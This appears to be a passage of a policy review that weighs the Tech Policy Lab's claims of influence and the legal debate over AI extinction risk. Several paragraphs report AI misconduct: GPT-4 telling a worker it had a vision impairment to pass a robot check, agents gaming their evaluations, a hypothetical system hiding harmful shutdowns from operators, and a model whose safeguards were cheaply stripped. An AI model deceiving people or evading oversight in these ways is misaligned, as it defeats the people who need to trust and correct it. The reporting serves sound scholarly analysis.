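By then several people had proposed a federal body for AI. R Street's *Washington's growing AI anxiety* mentions that Senator Brian Schatz had called for a commission. Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* (2018) reports that in October 2018 the advocacy group Public Knowledge proposed an authority that would lend expertise to existing regulators without becoming an overarching regulator. This proposal is much closer to Calo's design than the committee is. The general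 idea was older than these proposals. In a 2017 primer on AI policy, Calo recalled earlier calls for a Federal Automation Commission, which came to nothing.

*Institutional Options for Robot Governance* (2015), a paper by other scholars, called Calo's argument "compelling" and built on it. In Congress, the documents show only that Calo publicly supported a related bill, which at most counts as being consulted. The section of the Act that creates the committee does not mention his paper, but statutes rarely credit their sources. A citation is more likely to appear in the committee reports or floor debates, but the Lab does not point to one. Nothing so far supports the claim that Calo's paper caused Congress to act.

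The committee looks dormant. The Department of Commerce appointed its first 27 members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. FedScoop (2025) reported that in January 2025 the members voted for a list of ten priorities to send to President Trump. By July 2026 the official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, showed no scheduled meetings and told readers to email for the names of current members, though it still invited nominations. That month NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) reported that the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 advisory committees. NIST's page does not identify this committee as one of them.

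The Center for AI Standards and Innovation matches Calo's idea better. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the House Science Committee describes it as a hub for technical expertise. It tests the most advanced American and foreign models, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. It is part of NIST, one of the existing bodies Calo had thought unsuitable.

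### "Regulating Bot Speech"

The Lab's second claim is about a 2018 California bill on bots, the automated accounts that post and reply online. Calo and Madeline Lamo, who worked with the Lab as a law student, discussed such laws in "Regulating Bot Speech", which the *UCLA Law Review* published in 2019. The Lab says the work "appears to have resulted in changes" to the bill.

The article is about the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Lamo and Calo were concerned that enforcing a law that makes bots identify themselves could expose anonymous speakers, even though the law itself bans nothing and does not reveal who runs the account. If someone reports an anonymous critic of the local police as an unlabelled bot, the critic may have to prove that a person is writing the posts, and the easiest way to do this is to give up anonymity. People who dislike an opinion could therefore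 use the law to harass whoever holds it.

Lamo and Calo also thought bots were becoming a form of expression in their own right. The Twitter account with the Fox News film reviews was the comedian Stephen Colbert's idea, and a label might have spoiled the joke. They urged legislators to be cautious, in case a law aimed at fraud and propaganda also stifled satire, but did not conclude that legislators should leave bots alone.

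California's final law is fairly narrow. It forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Colbert's account probably wouldn't violate it. One would expect a law like this from legislators who had listened to Lamo and Calo, but any First Amendment lawyer might have led them to the same result.

California enacted the law in 2018 and the article appeared the next year, so any influence must have come through a draft or a conversation. To prove it, the Lab would need to show which words in the bill changed after legislators saw a draft, and preferably produce a letter or recollection from someone who worked on the text. Its report names no draft, legislator or amendment. The claim that the article changed the bill is therefore unverified, though it may be true, and the Lab's own qualifier, "appears", is about right.

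### Diverse Voices

The Lab makes a more precise claim about Diverse Voices, its panel method for draft policies, which dates from 2015. The panels consist of "experiential experts", the Lab's term for people who know a problem from their own lives. They hold short, focused discussions to identify what is missing from a draft, and its authors can then revise it. The Lab tried the method on its own white paper on augmented reality and on a strategy document on automated vehicles, then published an article on both in 2019.

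The method was then applied to Washington State's Access to Justice Technology Principles, which guide the use of technology in the state's justice system. Immigrants, rural residents, people who had been in prison and legal professionals took part in the panels. According to the Tech Policy Lab, their comments led to two new principles in the revised version, on preserving human touch and on language access. An online court form that saves a lawyer time may be useless to someone who has a poor connection, or who cannot read the instructions and has nobody to ask.

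This is the most persuasive of the four claims because the Lab says what Diverse Voices changed in the text and who asked for the change. Lassana Magassa and Friedman also described the process in a 2024 journal article, "Toward inclusive justice", but both belong to the group that invented the method, so their account is not independent. The adopted principles could confirm the new wording, and an earlier draft and the panels' comments would help show where it came from.

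Even if the account is entirely right, the influence it describes is limited in two ways. People who comment on a draft have less power than those who choose its subject, and the drafters are free to ignore them. A written principle also does not ensure that a court provides an interpreter. The Lab rightly claims only the change to the text. It also has a much clearer claim to credit here than in the case of the robotics commission, since Friedman, Magassa and Meg Young developed the method together at the Lab.

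### The White House workshop and the Senate

In May 2016 the Lab and the university's law school hosted the first of four public White House workshops on AI held around the country. Officials from the White House science and technology office attended, and the speakers included Balkin and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Calo described the aim in a press account of what seems to be the same event, reposted by Stanford CIS. He wanted the government to use means such as its power as a buyer and better coordination among agencies, rather than step in and regulate AI. This is close to what he had proposed in 2014.

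The event shows that the White House valued the Lab as a host and wanted to hear from the people it could bring together, but not that officials adopted anything they heard. The White House published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that October. If it cites the Lab's work or Calo's, this claim would move up the scale from consulted to cited, but the Lab's own report mentions no such citation.

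The Tech Policy Lab also says that a co-director, evidently Calo, testified to the Senate commerce committee "as a result of" the white paper on augmented reality, and drew on its recommendations. His later testimony, on using data against the coronavirus, was for a "paper hearing", in which senators and witnesses exchanged written statements, questions and answers. The Senate consulted him both times, but the Lab does not name any bill that followed.

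The augmented reality testimony is still good evidence for the Lab's way of working. Calo drew on eight co-authors and comments from a Diverse Voices panel for his recommendations to the Senate, which he could not have written alone.

### Advice and citations

The Lab's members have received many other requests for advice. In January 2018, for example, Calo answered written questions about AI from California's Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, and wrote that AI had "no straightforward, consensus definition" (Calo, 2018, *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*). A Lab team met Senator Cantwell after publishing a paper on farm technology in 2022. Lab researchers have advised an intelligence research agency and the JASONs, a group of scientists who advise the US government, on attacks against machine-learning systems. One co-director also chairs a three-member World Bank panel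 that reviews privacy complaints, a job that involves making decisions as well as giving advice.

The Lab's ten-year report names no official document that cites its work, though it includes a mention in *Newsweek* and a place on a *Forbes* list. Such documents may well exist. Reports by US agencies, the Congressional Research Service, the European Parliament and UNESCO are mostly public, and anyone can search them for the Lab's name, its members' names and the titles of their papers. The Lab has not published the results of such a search, which would be more useful to a sceptical reader than another list of meetings.

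## The dispute over long-term AI risk

Long-term AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though some people who use the term expect the danger within a few years. Calo has been the Lab's main public voice on the subject. He thinks the risk is low, and he argues that attention to extinction takes money and effort away from harms AI already causes. He first made this distraction argument in *Nature* in 2016, in a short article with the AI scholar Kate Crawford, and then developed it in a law review essay and a magazine piece.

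### The 2017 primer

Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) gave lawmakers and other newcomers a list of the questions he thought AI policy should address. The main ones were justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and the effects of automation on jobs and taxes. He also asked how the government should acquire expertise and how policymakers could correct their mistaken ideas about AI. He chose the word "policy" because he expected AI companies to prefer codes of ethics, which they can ignore without penalty.

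Calo discussed extinction in the last part, "On the AI Apocalypse". He thought AI posed no existential threat, "at least not in anything like the foreseeable future", and considered three ways it might cause extinction. First, AI might become conscious and kill everyone on purpose, which he considered science fiction. Second, it might destroy humanity while pursuing some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. Calo found this unlikely because the machine would have to be primitive enough to pursue one crude goal, yet advanced enough to outwit everybody. Third, people might use AI to attack society, for instance by compromising nuclear security. This worried him more, but he thought such an attack was unlikely to lead to extinction.

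He wrote that if there was any risk, "some thought and debate is worthwhile". But he objected to giving it too much attention, which could distract policymakers and discourage investment in research on AI's present effects.

Calo was blunter in an earlier draft, which The Irish Times (2017) quoted that August. He wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had "no formal training in the field". In the published essay, he attributed the point to others and referred to work experience instead of formal training, which was sensible because he describes himself there as a law professor "with no formal training in AI".

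### The 2023 essay

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers and technology executives signed it. Calo responded in the magazine Undark, writing that he respected many of the signers and believed most of them were genuinely concerned. His essay makes three independent arguments.

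Part of the dispute is about the facts. Calo saw "no obvious path" from current models, which predict the next word, sound or pixel, to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it.

He also argued that focusing on future harms could distract from present ones. He accepted that people could in theory deal with both, but said that in practice money and attention are finite, and he thought the statement's use of the word "priority" seemed to reflect this. He expected action against extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

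Finally, he argued that talking about a hypothetical threat serves AI companies' interests, partly because it costs them much less than fixing biased systems or making up for lost jobs. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, since a technology that could end humanity must be powerful. He added that American policymakers might treat the danger as a reason to invest heavily and regulate lightly, so that China does not get there first.

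The reason for distrusting the people who gave the warnings reversed between the two texts. In 2017 the complaint was that they did not work in AI. By 2023 many of them did, and Calo's complaint was that they profited from it. Either can be a fair reason for caution, but applying both leaves few people whose warnings would be taken seriously.

Calo does not seem to have changed his mind. In September 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab (2026), he told *The Seattle Times* that AI labs' calls to slow development may not be fully benevolent. Extinction did not come up in his October 2025 interview with Hendrix or in a March 2026 interview with UW News, the university's news service.

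### Legal scholars on the other side

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks regulators have neglected large-scale risks. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), he borrowed the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. He agreed that policymakers must tackle bias and privacy, but wanted them to prepare for much larger failures too. Most of his examples are far less severe than extinction. Without any hostile intent, an AI system told to save energy at water treatment plants might cut off their power, or learn to shut plants down only when the operators would not notice.

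Kolt proposed five principles, under which regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use varied methods that will not all fail together, choose methods they can scale up, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin went further, calling on governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting at the research stage and requiring approval before release, instead of dealing with each harmful use separately. They open with an experiment on a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. Researchers removed its safeguards for roughly $200, and it then gave step-by-step advice on recreating a deadly influenza virus. Arbel, Tokson and Lin concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon.

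They do not think an existential catastrophe is likely, but they argue that when nobody can work out the probabilities and the worst outcome is terrible, regulators should choose the policy with the least bad worst case. So they disagree with Calo less about the odds than about what to do when the odds are small. A weakness of their rule is that people can imagine a disaster for almost any technology. They limit the rule to plausible disasters, which again raises Calo's question of whether there is a path to such a disaster.

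None of these critics names the Lab as a target. Arbel and colleagues wrote that legal scholarship had "thus far offered little" on regulating AI as a technology, and named Kolt as one of two notable exceptions. Their criticism covers the kind of work the Lab does, but a footnote lists an article by Calo and Danielle Citron on automated government among other "excellent work", and their example of the distraction argument is a *Nature* editorial. The criticism is a little harsh on Calo, who proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to cover a whole technology, although it would not have approved systems before release.

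In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) asks how superintelligence would affect the legal system. He describes a startup whose founder leaves market research, product design and fundraising to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little supervision. The agents might sign contracts, break a website's terms of service or mislead investors. Other agents might draft or enforce laws. Kolt doubts that the threat of punishment would work on such agents, whose motives may be very different from a person's or a company's. If they became more capable than people, it might also be impossible to disable them.

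He admits there are compelling reasons to doubt that superintelligence (AI that generally outperforms humans) is feasible, but still thinks it prudent "to at least entertain the possibility". He also cites Calo and Citron's article as an example of criticism of automated government. Two of his funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, support work on AI risk. If Calo's point about interests is taken seriously, it applies to these funders and to Microsoft's gifts to the Lab.

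### Is there a path to catastrophe?

Calo's factual argument has aged worst. In 2017 he was convinced that nothing in AI research pointed the way to fully modelling the intelligence of even a lower mammal. Companies now sell agents that do the software work of skilled engineers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, cyber capability and the ability to speed up AI research. Models learn by predicting the next word, but that fact turned out to be little help in judging what they would be able to do.

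Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Arbel and colleagues cite, also answers Calo's objection to the paperclip machine. It holds that a system's abilities and goals are independent, so a very capable system could still pursue a pointless goal. Calo also quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, as saying that computers do not have testosterone. But a system with no urge to dominate might still seek control of resources if that would help it achieve almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

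In 2024 Arbel and colleagues found relatively little evidence of AI systems seeking power, but fairly strong evidence of deception. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a hired worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Kolt adds that agents tend to game the measures people use to judge them, which makes safety tests harder to trust. Some of the steps toward extinction that Calo could not see in 2023 are now visible, though these findings do not establish a full path to it.

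Greater capability does not show how likely the remaining steps are. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction, and people do not agree on what counts as "doom".

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, gives sceptics better support. It found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Some papers tied the loss of control to machine consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would depend on. The reviewers want more attention to how society uses AI now, which is close to Calo's advice.

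Their review assesses the quality of published arguments, and a badly argued risk can still be real. They searched for papers in September 2024, before the latest AI agents came out, and left out blogs and books, which they acknowledge make up much of the debate. The review is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it does not refute Kolt's example of water plants, where the danger has nothing to do with consciousness.

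### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from the popular media. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
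- It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.

The argument then adds a second premise, that these effects distract from present harms.

They found the argument "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone worried about AI. Google's chief executive responded publicly when the company's image generator produced biased pictures, so the company does not appear to have been avoiding present harms. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

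Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not a neutral verdict. Uuk and his co-authors also aimed to test a general argument, not any one person's. Calo's argument depends mainly on scarcity, since time spent on extinction is taken from work on bias. Uuk and his co-authors argue that attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize cleaning biased training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

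Arbel and colleagues think concern about present harms and concern about long-term risk reinforce each other. Lawmakers could build on rules for present harms when new dangers appear, and fear of catastrophe could win support for regulation from people who do not normally worry about discrimination or privacy. They compare this to climate change, where people who recognize the long-term risk are also likely to recognize current damage.

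Experimental evidence supports a weaker claim, that one concern need not displace the other. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to warnings about extinction. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi said that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiment does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were Calo's main concerns.

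There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction diverts money from work on present harms. In 2024 Kolt reported that only around two percent of papers at the leading AI conference related to safety, and that far fewer resources went to large-scale risks than to well-documented harms. If he was right, work on large-scale risks had few resources that could have been diverted from present harms. The Lab still attracts money for work on present harms. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Lab News* (2024), Caliskan won a National Science Foundation award of $603,342 to study bias in generative AI. Nobody knows how much more such work would have received if people had never talked about extinction, so the distraction argument is unproven rather than refuted. But Calo, who made the argument, gave no figures for it in either text.

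### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

The events of September 2026 fit poorly with the marketing explanation. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed him, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that some people saw this as fear marketing ahead of the company's initial public offering.

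Coxon's warning would have been strange marketing, since Coxon had just quit and investors are unlikely to be reassured when a company's own safety lead says it has no plan. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He made this change of view public while joining OpenAI's board, so he still had ties to the industry.

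Swoboda and colleagues add that industries usually play down their dangers, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning the authorities about safety risks. A company that used fear to sell its products would have little reason to prevent such warnings.

Calo said in 2023 that most signers were sincere, and his argument does not depend on anyone lying. A public fixation on extinction could still benefit the industry. For instance, a slowdown might protect the companies already in the lead. This is a good reason to look closely at the rules AI companies ask for, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

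A person can also doubt superintelligence without reaching Calo's conclusion. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames reckless experiments on the labs' pursuit of superintelligence. He wants outside intervention because he does not expect the labs to reform themselves.

### The Lab's research and the common ground

The Lab's research does not appear to focus on loss of control over AI. The papers at the top of the Tech Policy Lab's *Research Papers* page cover AI-generated sexual images made without consent, ChatGPT's abilities as a research assistant, and American law on generative AI, among other subjects. Older work covers genetic genealogy services, smart-home apps and online dating. The selected publications on Calo's CV include the 2017 primer and the *Nature* article, but no other title there suggests a discussion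 of extinction or loss of control.

The Lab's security research comes closer to the concerns about long-term risk. Its experiments with altered stop signs showed that someone can make a machine-learning system fail without breaking into it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such a system. "Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" asks whether computer crime law covers these attacks and whether it discourages people from testing systems for safety.

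The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely prohibits accessing computers without permission. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign could cause a crash without ever touching the car's software. Courts that read the law narrowly may not consider this person a hacker, but a broad reading may also cover a researcher who fools the same car to report the fault. Researchers who try to make a chatbot give dangerous advice face similar uncertainty.

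In the 2017 primer, Calo listed this statute among the real or perceived barriers to outside scrutiny of AI, along with trade secret law and the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. The Lab returned to the subject in May 2024, when it held a public discussion of AI and security research with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Calo and Kohno took part.

Calo has since made protecting researchers and whistleblowers one of his main proposals. He told Hendrix that these are the people who discover what is wrong with a technology. Outside researchers, for example, found that Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road. But when a New York University team studied political advertising on Facebook, the company sent the team a cease-and-desist letter, ostensibly under the same computer crime law. Calo wants better protection for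 people who test systems for "safety, bias, privacy, and so on". He told UW News that with this protection and real expertise inside government, society could work out what might go wrong without waiting for the harm to happen.

This is close to Kolt's principle of anticipation, and the Volkswagen case resembles his AI system that shuts down water plants only when nobody is watching. Researchers need the same legal protection whether they are testing for racial bias or for signs that a model would resist being shut down. The OpenAI whistleblowers needed it too. Calo and the scholars who worry about catastrophe could therefore support the same law on testing and disclosure, but they would still have to settle what happens when a tester finds something dangerous. Arbel and colleagues want a regulator that can keep the system off the market, a power that legal protection for testers does not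 create.
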